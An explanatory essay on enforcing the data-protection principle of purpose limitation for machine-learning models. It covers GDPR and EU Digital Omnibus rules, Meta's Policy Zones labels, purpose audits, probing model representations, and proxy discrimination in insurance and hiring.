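# Can purpose limitation be enforced inside a learned model?

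## What purpose limitation requires of a model

Purpose limitation, a principle of data protection law, requires anyone who collects personal data to state what the data are for and not to use them later for an incompatible purpose. Organisations mostly comply by setting rules for who can access the data, what contracts permit, and how long files stay on a server. Machine learning makes these rules less effective, because a model trained on the data can be used in places where the data are never sent.

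*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. Psychiatric patients volunteer recordings of their speech to medical researchers, who use them to train a model that detects depression from a voice. The patients consent because they want better diagnosis. Later, a company that builds software for evaluating job interviews obtains the model, and employers can then screen applicants for depression without asking any medical questions. The applicants never dealt with the researchers, and the recordings may never have left the hospital. The case is plausible, since research groups and companies already work on detecting psychiatric disorders from speech. The paper also cites the UK Biobank, a large medical research database that shared anonymised datasets with insurance providers.

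### The rule and the compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, sets out the principle of purpose limitation. A controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must collect the data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier find a similar principle in the Fair Information Practice Principles of 1973, and counterparts in the laws of China, South Africa and California.

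The prohibition covers only new purposes that are incompatible with the original one. *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) divides the assessment into two steps: whether the new purpose differs from the original and, if so, whether the two are compatible. If a shop collected customer addresses to deliver parcels and then uses them to train a recommender system, the data fields stay the same but the purpose changes, so the shop must assess whether the new purpose is compatible.

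Under Article 6(4), the controller must consider, among other things, any link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data (health data weigh heavily), the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. Most of these factors are easy to apply to the patients' recordings. Diagnosis and hiring have no link, patients speak to a hospital in confidence, and the data concern mental health. The consequences factor is harder to apply because it concerns the people whose data the controller holds, while the people this reuse could harm are job applicants.

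The controller can skip the compatibility test if it obtains fresh consent or if a statute authorises the new use, and further processing for scientific research counts as compatible if safeguards apply. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider the principle rather weak in practice because controllers judge compatibility themselves, by loose criteria, and can avoid the question by obtaining consent. Funta and Kohlenz read Article 6(4) more strictly, as allowing only limited changes of purpose. Both views may well be right, since the first is about how controllers behave and the second is about what the text means.

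Funta and Kohlenz doubt that a developer states a specific enough purpose by referring only to "machine learning" or model training. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, has given developers practical guidance on how specific to be. If a developer builds a system for one known use, the purpose of development follows from that use. In the CNIL's example, an organisation gathers photographs of trains with passengers on board to train an algorithm that measures how busy stations are. The developer of a general-purpose system cannot know its later uses, so the stated purpose must combine the type of system with the capabilities that the developer can reasonably foresee. The CNIL accepts the development of a voice recognition model that can identify a speaker and the speaker's language, age and gender, but not "development of a generative AI model", which names no capabilities. For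 scientific research, it accepts a less precise purpose, which the researchers can clarify as the project goes on.

A purpose of this kind lists abilities but does not specify whom the voice model will judge or for what. The CNIL therefore wants the developer to remind users that they must define their own purpose for deployment. As good practice, it also recommends naming the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and any functions excluded by design, for example by leaving feelings off the list of classes that a classifier can output.

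### Two restrictions on a model

Purpose limitation restricts which facts about a person a model may use for a given decision, and which decisions the finished model may be used for.

An employer may try to predict from an application how well someone will do the job. This prediction is the permitted task, and the applicant's mental health is a forbidden attribute, meaning information that the model may not use for this purpose. A hiring model trained only on past applications breaks the restriction on information if it infers from gaps in CVs which applicants have probably been ill and lowers their scores, even though nobody has passed the model to a new user. An employer who runs the depression detector on applicants breaks the restriction on reuse, although the detector still computes exactly what the researchers built it to compute.

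Both breaches can occur in one system. In the version of the case that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier work out in most detail, an insurance company acquires the detector and builds it into a larger risk-assessment model that takes voice samples from a telephone hotline. The estimate of a psychiatric condition is then an intermediate number used to compute a risk score. It need not appear in any file or output, and someone who inspects only the scores will not find it.

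### When a finished model falls outside the law

The GDPR governs only personal data, so whether purpose limitation applies to a trained model depends on whether the model is itself personal data. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples, and these are not labelled with people's names. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out a test in its Opinion 28/2024 of 17 December 2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data, intentionally or not, by querying it. Authorities assess this case by case, considering all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably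 likely to use. The GDPR, including purpose limitation, applies to the model only if it fails this test.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier base their argument on models that qualify as anonymous, and they follow the data through three steps. First, researchers collect the patients' recordings, and the GDPR applies. Next, they store a trained model. If they used a technique such as differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record leaves a recognisable trace, the model is anonymous even though the recordings were not. Finally, somebody applies the model to a new person. That person's voice and score are personal data, but the purpose for which the patients gave their recordings no longer binds anyone, because anonymisation has removed the legal link to the recordings and the new person was never one of the patients. Oddly, this means the model can circulate more freely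 when the hospital protects its patients' privacy better.

Under the GDPR, an employer needs a lawful ground to estimate anyone's mental health. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that this protection, which applies only when the model is used, is not enough, because applicants for jobs, housing or insurance often have to agree to such an assessment: refusal ends the application. Consent under the GDPR must be free, so a court might well reject some of this consent, but violations are hard to prove and single cases rarely reach a court. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would therefore regulate possession and transfer of the model instead of waiting for each use.

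In their view, the EU's AI Act does not close the gap either. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, largely according to an intended purpose that the provider declares, and most of its duties attach when a system goes on the market. Providers of high-risk systems must be open about the original purpose of data collection, but the Act does not require the system's purpose to be compatible with that original purpose, and it does not treat selling a model on as a risk category. The paper dates from January 2024, before the final text of the Act was public. In a June 2025 talk with the same title, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) still placed the reuse of trained models outside both laws.

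Their remedy would let an organisation train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. A companion rule for datasets, including anonymised ones, would require whoever trains a model to be able to prove why the data were originally collected, and to keep to that purpose. Before training, the developer would also assess what else the model could be used for, intended or not. If the assessment found high-risk uses, the developer would have to register the model in a public database. Anyone who wanted to release the weights of such a model would need permission from a supervisory authority, which could instead order "hosted access", where outsiders send queries to the model but never receive a copy.

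The proposal would settle whether the interview company may lawfully run the detector, but the detector would work just as well as before, because a copy of the weights computes the same score in an employer's office as in a clinic. Registers, licences, hosted access, purpose labels and access control all belong to what one can call the policy layer, which is everything that governs a model from outside. The restriction on information differs because the insurer's hidden estimate is inside a computation, and nobody can tell from a register entry whether it is there.

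### Present in a model, or used by it

A model's inputs are called *features*, which are measurable properties such as the pitch of a voice, the length of its pauses or, in a CV, years of employment. A neural network passes the features through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, or vector, which researchers call a *representation* or embedding of the input. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers stand for, and they come to represent whatever was useful in training.

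To test whether an attribute can be read from a representation, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the attribute using only the numbers in the representation. They train it on the model's representations of people whose attribute they already know, then test it on people left out of the probe's training.

A common measure of a classifier's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, counting ties as half. Suppose a probe scores two people with depression at 0.9 and 0.4, and two people without it at 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a person with depression and a person without it, and the person with depression scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

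A high AUROC shows that the information is present. It does not show that the model uses it. Imagine a hiring model whose last representation has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and whose final score is

$$\text{score} = 0.8\,h_1 + 0\cdot h_2.$$

If $h_2$ tracks depression perfectly, a probe will reach an AUROC of 1, even though changing $h_2$ has no effect on the score. To show that the model uses the information, an investigator has to alter it, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the output changes. Even then, $h_1$ may itself correlate with depression, in which case the score tracks the forbidden attribute through a proxy.

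A failed probe can also mislead, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot detect. Suppose a representation contains two numbers, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a person has the attribute exactly when the two numbers are equal. A linear probe, which can only weight the numbers and add them, scores 0.5, no better than guessing. But the product of the two numbers gives the attribute exactly, and a later layer of the network can compute that product.

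Purpose limitation mainly governs what a controller does with data and why, but information that is merely present in a model can also matter legally. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, so one can argue that a hiring model processes health data when it computes an estimate of depression, even if the estimate does not affect its output. The CNIL's example of a function excluded by design is similarly unclear, because a classifier with no class for feelings cannot output one, but its representations may still contain everything needed to infer them.

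### Erase or block: the Digital Omnibus

Pending changes to the GDPR would treat presence and use separately. They are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Its amendments to the AI Act are in force, but those to the GDPR are not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text.

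The Council's position contains a new Article 88bis, which would let companies develop and operate AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. The article concerns the lawful ground for processing, which is a separate requirement from purpose limitation. An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, expressly keeps all other principles of the GDPR in place. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb, however, predicts in the organisation's statement *AI* (2026) that large companies will use everything they have ever collected, with almost no limits, for any project that has some AI component.

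An exception for sensitive data, such as health records, is more relevant here. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the October version, under which sensitive data may sit in training data only incidentally and as a residue; companies may not gather them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. The May draft would also let a company refrain from erasing the data if the effort were manifestly disproportionate, notably if it would have to re-engineer the model. The company would have to document its assessment and monitor whether its measures work. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked in February for clarity on the scope of the exception.

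None of this would apply to the depression detector. Its developers need health data for their purpose, and the May draft does not allow the exception in that case, so they must rely on another ground, such as the patients' explicit consent. Moreover, the duty concerns sensitive data left over from training, while the danger is what the detector can infer about people who were never in the training set.

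For models that do fall under the exception, the wording of the fallback duty will determine how far into the model enforcement must reach. The May draft requires the controller to protect leftover data from "being used to infer outputs", which restricts its use. The October text, as Cornelißen summarizes it, requires only that the data not appear in outputs. A filter on the model's answers could satisfy this narrower duty but not the one in the May draft, because data can affect a score without appearing in it.

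## Enforcing purpose around the model

Purpose-based access control, which Byun and Li worked out for relational databases, builds purpose limitation into the rules for reading data. An administrator labels data with its allowed purposes. Anyone who sends a query must state its purpose, and the database returns only data labeled for that purpose. If a hospital labels its voice recordings "diagnosis", a query for marketing will not return them.

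People can state a false purpose, so Byun and colleagues also attach purposes to job roles, and the database grants access only if the purpose of the user's role matches that of the data. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) points out that this method gives no way to decide which purposes belong to which role and does not control what users do with the data once they have them. For example, some hospitals let physicians open any record because a refusal could be dangerous in an emergency, but a physician can use the same access to read about a neighbour.

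### Following data through a company

Access rules can also stop applying to data when a program copies it into a new table. Meta (2024) describes this problem in its first attempts at purpose limitation. Its engineers wrote checks into the code and kept access lists for datasets, so they had to store the data for each purpose separately and audit the checks again whenever the code changed. They then added data lineage, a graph of which datasets feed which others. The graph showed where data had gone but could not stop a transfer as it happened, and people still had to audit many datasets one by one.

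Meta then built Policy Zones, a system based on information flow control, which requires anything a program computes from labelled data to carry restrictions at least as strict as those on the source. Meta illustrates it with a rule that programs may use "banana data" for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. When a web request loads data from a banana table, the system flags the request because nobody has declared its purpose. An engineer labels the request, and the system then flags two logs that the request writes to. The engineer labels the first log and deletes the code that sends banana data to the second. Until this point the system has only recorded violations. After the engineer switches it to enforcement, it blocks any new code from writing banana data to an unlabelled place.

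Most processing in Meta's data warehouse consists of database queries. A parser identifies which tables each query reads and writes. Another program checks that every label on the source tables permits the job's purpose. Meta (2025) reports that the system controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. Purpose labels can therefore work at the scale of a very large company, although Meta does not report how often the labels are wrong.

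The labels take a lot of upkeep. A query's output inherits a label even if the query touches labelled data only incidentally, so labels spread to data that do not need them. Engineers can stop the spread by "reclassifying" an output, sometimes after expert review. Meta first used a more expressive language for its rules but dropped it because engineers could not work out why the system had blocked a flow. The labels are now a flat list of readable names, such as MESSAGING_DATA. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), written by a Meta engineer, describes three early designs that the company had to rework, including a single policy meant to cover every purpose requirement.

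### Labels on trained models

Meta applies the same checks when it trains AI models. Every training job has a "model type" that describes the model's business purpose. Meta trains spam filters on data about messages, such as delivery times, but not on their content. The filter inherits the label MESSAGING_DATA, and any later job that loads it, for instance to train it further, must meet that label's requirements.

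This addresses the restriction on reuse. If a hospital ran such a system, a depression detector trained on its patients' voices would carry the same label as the recordings, and a program that ran the detector on job applicants would fail the check. Changing the detector itself could hardly achieve this, because it performs the same computation on patients and applicants. An auditor can also read the labels without understanding neural networks, and Meta can withdraw a permitted purpose without retraining anything, because it keeps the permitted purposes in a central configuration.

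A copy of the weights on an employer's server runs without any check, so the protection covers only the hospital's own systems. It can also fail within those systems, because Meta's rules may let engineers drop a label after applying differential privacy, the same technique that can take a model outside the GDPR. If the hospital reclassified the detector on this ground, the label would no longer stop its own staff from using it on applicants.

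The label also applies to the model as a whole. Meta's software checks the training job from outside, much as it checks a query without looking at individual rows. If engineers train a model on messaging data mixed with other data, the label records that messaging data was used, but nobody can tell from the label which weights or outputs depend on that data.

### What makes an action serve a purpose

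Policy Zones and purpose-based access control both rely on people to declare purposes correctly. According to Kirti's *Approaches and Challenges to Purpose Limitation across Diverse Data Uses*, the industry does not yet have a well-defined way to translate purpose restrictions into code. Tschantz and colleagues address a more basic question, what it means for an action to be for a purpose. They argue that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible. The plan may fail, so a physician who orders a test to treat a patient has ordered it for treatment even if the test finds nothing.

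An auditor can use this definition to check a log of someone's actions. The auditor first builds a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them, and the probability $t(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. A reward $r(s,a)$ measures how well the action serves the permitted purpose. The auditor then computes $V^*(s)$, the best total reward that anyone could expect from situation $s$ onwards, where each step of delay multiplies later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. A logged action breaks the rule if

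$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} t(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s') < V^*(s).$$

The left side is the most the person could still expect after taking the action, so the inequality means a better action was available. The algorithm also flags actions that contribute nothing, such as sending out a record after the diagnosis is complete.

In the paper's main example, a physician takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to a private practice for analysis. The physician owns the practice, so the auditor suspects that the motive was profit. A diagnosis has a reward of 12, and nine times out of ten the X-ray alone is enough to make one. If the physician sends the record anyway, the diagnosis comes one step later and, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, is worth only 10.8, so the referral was not for treatment. In the tenth case the X-ray is not enough, and a referral is the best plan for treatment. But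 a physician who cared only about profit would have made the same referral and left the same log. Such an audit can therefore prove that someone broke a rule that data may be used only for treatment, but not that they followed it.

Tschantz and colleagues surveyed 187 people to find out whether they understand "purpose" this way. The survey described a hospital whose policy allows it to share medical records with specialists only for treatment. When a case worker shared a record with the sole goal of treating the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the goal was to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71% said the case worker had not obeyed it. The questions mentioned plans explicitly, which may have encouraged people to judge by them.

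The method is hard to apply outside such examples, because the auditor must model everything the person could have done. In one test, a model with 16,250 situations took between 4 and 70 minutes to check on a small laptop.

### Acting as if ignorant

A log records a physician's referral, but it usually doesn't show whether a fact was used in a decision. In a second paper, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013) extend the definition to rules about information. They consider an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing but cannot avoid receiving it, because its database returns gender along with other details. The network has three advertisements. The first earns 9 from a woman and 3 from a man, the second earns 7 from either, and the third earns 3 from a woman and 9 from a man.

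If the network used gender, it would show women the first advertisement and men the third. If it did not know a visitor's gender and half of all visitors were women, it would expect $0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 3 = 6$ from the first or third and 7 from the second, so it would show everyone the second. The network keeps its promise if it makes the same choice it would make without knowing the visitor's gender.

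Formally, the auditor groups together all observations that differ only in the forbidden information. When the network receives an observation $o$, it must update its beliefs as if it had learned only that the observation belongs to the group $[o]$. Its new belief that the world is in state $q'$ is then

$$\beta'(q') = \Pr(Q' = q' \mid O \in [o],\, A = a,\, B = \beta),$$

where $a$ is its last action and $\beta$ its earlier belief. It then makes the best plan it can on the basis of these beliefs.

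Tschantz and colleagues offer a strict and a weak version of this requirement. Under the strict version, the network must actually have chosen its plan in this way. Under the weak version, its actions need only match a plan that it could have chosen in this way. An auditor with only a log can test only the weak version, which leaves a loophole. Suppose the second advertisement comes in two equally profitable designs, and the network shows one to women and the other to men. Each choice passes the audit on its own, even though the network treats women and men differently. The auditor can detect this by comparing the designs shown to many visitors.

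The strict version concerns how the agent reaches its decision. An auditor cannot observe this in a person but can at least try to examine it in a model whose weights are available. A prompt instructing the model to ignore gender also calls for simulated ignorance but does not guarantee it.

### Inferences from permitted data

Even the strict version allows the network to guess a visitor's gender from other information. The paper itself contains a small example. Some visitors have no gender in the database, and an auditor might decide that the network may take notice of a blank entry, as long as it treats "female" and "male" alike. But if women leave the field blank more often than men, a blank entry is evidence that the visitor is a woman. If $p$ is the share of women among visitors with a blank entry, the first advertisement earns more than the second when

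$$9p + 3(1-p) > 7,$$

which is true when $p$ is above two thirds. The network would then show these visitors the advertisement for women and still satisfy the definition. The auditor could put blank entries in the same group as the others, but only after realising that they reveal something about gender.

Purpose labels have the same weakness. An employer can label a column of health records so that no hiring model may train on it, and a system like Policy Zones will block any training job that uses it. But if the model learns to infer past illness from gaps in CVs, every data flow is permitted, and the estimate of illness never appears in a table that could be labelled. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) cites studies that inferred political convictions, sexual preferences and personality traits from sources such as social media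 and film ratings. The employer could also label employment dates as health data, but the hiring model would then lose information it may legitimately need.

### Whether data-driven systems can comply

Biega and Finck conclude that purpose limitation remains feasible, though difficult to implement, in systems that profile people, personalise services or make decisions about them. They reach the same conclusion about data minimisation, the rule that a controller may process only the personal data that its purpose requires. Critics had argued that neither principle could survive in an economy built on large datasets.

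Their evidence is strongest for minimisation. In personalised search and many other applications, each additional piece of data improves results less than the one before, and simulations of recommender systems worked well with only recent data. Goldsteen, Ezov, Shmelkin and colleagues (2021), in *Data minimization for GDPR compliance in machine learning models*, removed some of a model's input features or made them less precise, in some cases without reducing accuracy. Reducing the data can limit what a model is able to infer, but a method that preserves accuracy will tend to keep a proxy for a forbidden attribute if the proxy helps prediction. Minimisation can also conflict with fairness, because cutting data may harm some groups more than others, and a company that holds no data on gender will find it harder to check whether its system treats women and men equally.

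Biega and Finck are more sceptical about the duty to specify a purpose, which they consider largely a matter of skilled legal drafting. "Improving user experience" is too vague, but a video service that wrote "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely pass. They think the compatibility test constrains controllers more.

They also suggest that the compatibility of two purposes could be measured by whether improvements in one go along with improvements in the other. An outdoor shop could then use ratings of hiking gear to recommend hiking clothes. They warn that such correlations can be spurious. The measure also leaves out the possible harm to the people concerned, which the GDPR requires controllers to consider.

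The GDPR's exception for statistics could weaken the test further. It treats further processing for statistical purposes as compatible, provided nobody uses the results to make decisions about particular people. Biega and Finck think training a model on many people's data might qualify, but applying it to one person would not. In some recommender systems the two steps are hard to separate, because the system trains one model on everyone's data and uses it to produce each person's recommendations.

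Anyone can read a company's declared purposes, but Biega and Finck found virtually no way to check whether its systems keep to them. They knew of no method for testing this from outside the company, and they expected manual audits to need its close cooperation.

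## How forbidden information arrives through correlated features

Developers often try to keep a model from using a forbidden attribute by deleting the column that holds it. This removes the information only if nothing else in the data correlates with the attribute, and usually something does. For example, the college named on a CV can signal an applicant's race, and gaps in employment can signal illness.

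Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance prices, have worked out what a model does when the column is missing. Let $Y$ be the cost of a customer's claims, $X$ the features an insurer may use, and $D$ the forbidden attribute. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, start from an identity of probability theory:

$$E[Y\mid X] = \sum_d E[Y\mid X, D=d]\;P(D=d\mid X).$$

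The left side is the average cost of customers with features $X$, which is what a model trained without $D$ learns to predict. On the right, $E[Y\mid X,D=d]$ is the average cost of customers with those features who belong to group $d$, and $P(D=d\mid X)$ is the probability that a customer with those features is in that group. The two sides are equal, so an accurate model prices each customer as if it had first estimated the customer's group from the other features. Nobody has to program this estimate, and it need not exist in the model as a separate number.

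### Car insurance without the question about sex

Suppose that men cost a car insurer 1,000 a year on average, women cost 500, and nothing else affects the cost. Customers drive two types of car in equal numbers. Men own 80% of the cars of type A and 20% of those of type B. The insurer deletes sex from its data and trains a model on car type alone. The model's prices will be

$$\text{A: } 0.8\times 1000 + 0.2\times 500 = 900, \qquad \text{B: } 0.2\times 1000 + 0.8\times 500 = 600.$$

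The type of car has no effect on cost, so the entire price difference of 300 comes from what the car type reveals about the driver's sex. The average man pays 840 and the average woman 660. A woman who drives a type A car pays 900, but she would pay 500 if the price were openly based on sex.

With more data, the insurer can guess a customer's sex more accurately. Suppose it also knows each customer's phone brand, which again splits 80 to 20 between the sexes and is independent of the car within each sex. A customer with the typically male car and the typically male phone is a man with probability 16/17, and the price rises to 971. With a third feature of the same kind, it reaches 992. Each feature alone is a fairly weak clue, but the three together nearly restore the deleted column. Lindholm and colleagues point out more generally that the price computed without $D$ approaches the price computed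 with it as $X$ comes to determine $D$.

### Replacing the guess with a constant

Their remedy is to keep the first factor in the formula and replace the second with a fixed distribution $P^*$ that is the same for every customer:

$$h^*(X) = \sum_d E[Y\mid X, D=d]\;P^*(D=d).$$

In the car example, half the customers are men, so the insurer gives each sex a weight of 50% whatever car the customer drives. The price for drivers of either type of car is then $0.5\times 1000 + 0.5\times 500 = 750$. Lindholm and colleagues call this the discrimination-free price.

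The method leaves some differences in place. In a made-up health insurance portfolio from the same paper, women are 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers, and they claim more often than men whether or not they smoke. A model that doesn't use sex expects 0.229 claims per policy from smokers and 0.176 from non-smokers. Fixing the share of women in both groups at the overall level of 45% changes these figures to 0.200 and 0.184. Smokers still pay more because they claim more often than non-smokers of the same sex, but the gap in expected claims shrinks from 0.053 to 0.016 because about 70% of the apparent effect of smoking was due to sex.

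The new prices would no longer cover all the claims, only 110.8 of the 112 the portfolio produced. The insurer can correct this by setting the share of women in the formula to 48.3% instead of the true 44.8%, since the method works with any fixed distribution.

A harder problem arises when some value of a permitted feature occurs in only one group. If the insurer records that a customer has a degree from a girls' college, the formula requires an estimate of what men with that degree would cost, but there are no such men. The insurer must then drop the feature or extrapolate from an assumption it cannot check.

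There is more than one way to define a price that does not depend on an attribute such as sex. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a premium that, in its example, rises with a customer's riskiness until it exceeds even the best estimate for men, the riskier group. A regulator that asked for prices that do not depend on sex would have to specify which definition it meant.

### Holding the attribute in order not to use it

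To compute the discrimination-free price, the insurer has to know what men and women with the same features cost, so it needs the sex of the customers in its training data, but not of new customers. If a rule bars the insurer from collecting this attribute, it is left with the price of 900 for type A and cannot correct it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) studies how to calculate such prices from privacy-protected versions of the attribute. In its simulations too, a price calculated without gender still discriminates through smoking status.

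A company needs data on group membership even to find the proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for lenders, who commonly look for features that correlate strongly with a protected group. An overall correlation can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only a few people. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, imagines a feature that is 0 for everyone outside the group and 1 for some of its members. A flexible model can use that value to treat those few people differently.

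Sharma's test therefore looks at the most revealing value, or range of values, of each feature. It flags the feature if the share of group members there reaches a threshold

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the whole population and $B$, the Bayes factor, is the strength of evidence that the company regards as too much. The adjustment for $\pi$ matters for small groups. If a lender flagged only values whose holders were 95% group members, a group that makes up half the population would need a Bayes factor of 19, but one that makes up 3% would need 614. With $B$ fixed at 19 for everyone, the threshold for the small group falls to 37%.

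In the car example, type A has a Bayes factor of 4, so a lender with a threshold of 19 would allow it, even though it changes the price by 300. The Bayes factor test measures how much a feature reveals about the group, but measuring how much a model uses that feature requires a formal test of proxy use. The Bayes factor test also examines features one at a time, so it would miss what the car, phone and a third clue reveal together.

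American lenders rarely observe race directly. According to Sharma, they usually estimate this forbidden attribute from surnames and addresses to test whether their models can infer it.

EU law became more permissive about such checks in 2026. The GDPR gives special protection to certain categories of data, including health, ethnic origin and religion. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process these data, exceptionally, to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds Article 4a, which extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Its recitals give the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias can shut some groups out of public services. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review,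 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists strict conditions. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient. The organisation must limit reuse by technical means, pseudonymise the data, control and document access, and prevent other parties from accessing them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article permits bias correction but does not create a general duty to do it.

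Sex is not one of the GDPR's special categories, so the car insurer can hold it without relying on Article 4a. An insurer that wanted to average out ethnic origin or health would need that article. Training a model on the attribute in order to neutralise it is arguably a correction of bias, but the duty to delete is hard to reconcile with recalculating prices every year, because the company needs the attribute each time.

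Article 4a in effect creates a new purpose for sensitive data and surrounds it with rules from the policy layer. Disability organisations worry about whether those rules will hold. In a June briefing, the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that the proposal made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users of AI, which it considered especially dangerous for groups who already face discrimination. The objection has some merit, because a company that holds health data for bias correction can also misuse them, though it cannot check its model for bias without them.

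### Race in X-rays and personal facts in prose

One can list the features in a table of customers and look for suspicious ones, but images and text have no such list. In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which clinicians cannot do, and reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reviews later research on how this works. The signal is spread across the image, so a hospital cannot crop it out. Burns and colleagues could identify race from a histogram of grey levels, which records only how many pixels have each brightness and contains no anatomical information. The position in which the technician takes the picture also contributes a good deal.

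*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of radiology images differ. Its developers trained a model to predict race from 15,000 chest X-rays, split equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and then compared the images that the model most confidently assigned to White and to Asian patients. They conclude that such predictions rest largely on non-biological confounders. If that is right, a model learns race partly from the circumstances of care, and a hospital could remove some of the signal by standardising how it takes images. Wang and colleagues, whose work the preprocessing study also reviews, found that training on randomly altered copies of the images can substantially reduce a model's potential to use demographic shortcuts.

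Diagnostic models may make little use of this signal. The preprocessing study reports that models trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a baseline model trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. It infers that the diagnostic models learned racial shortcuts only slightly, if at all. The formula suggests why this might happen. If the image itself shows the disease clearly, race adds little to the prediction, so training does little to make the model rely on it.

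Written text also reveals personal facts. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had language models guess attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit users' comments. One user had complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, matched human-assigned labels with its first guess about 85% of the time. Models in 2026 are far more capable, so their accuracy is probably higher. An employer who removes names and dates of birth from cover letters therefore removes only the details a human reader would notice first, and a model may still infer personal attributes from the remaining text.

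### When proxies are inevitable

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a capable learner will find proxies whenever the forbidden trait itself helps predict the outcome. They define proxy discrimination more narrowly than unequal results, as a practice that harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of that harm.

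In one hypothetical, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it reveals genetic risk. It would probably add nothing to a model that already included applicants' genetic data, so it is a proxy for genes. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if Black applicants pay more as a result, because it would predict claims equally well in a model that included everyone's race.

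On this argument, training keeps any correlation that improves prediction, whatever the reason for it. If a forbidden trait is predictive and the permitted data do not capture the same information more directly, anything that correlates with the trait will improve prediction. Banning the obvious proxies only makes the model rely on less obvious ones, such as viewing habits, spending or location. Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" in these circumstances, even if nobody at the firm intends it or knows about it.

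How long the problem lasts depends on why the trait is predictive. Sometimes the trait is the cause. The gene for Huntington's disease almost entirely determines who will develop it, so no amount of other data makes the gene irrelevant, and an insurer's model barred from using genetic tests can use visits to a support group's website instead. In other cases, the trait stands in for something hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers used sex because they could not observe care. Once insurers can record sudden stops through telematics, devices that track how a car is driven, sex adds less to the model's predictions. In a third kind of case, the cause is easy to measure but missing from the data. If a job requires tall people and the data omit height, a model may infer sex from film choices as a proxy for height, which it would have no reason to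 do if the data included height.

The formula supports the argument but also shows its limits. A model without $D$ picks up the attribute's influence only if costs differ between people with the same features in different groups, and the features help predict the group. If the first condition fails, the guess about $D$ has no effect on the price. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example where the price is the same with or without the attribute, so there is no indirect discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz discuss a possible real case, American insurers' use of credit records. Much of the available evidence suggests that these records predict claims because they measure how careful people are, though critics suspect that the records act as a proxy for race or income.

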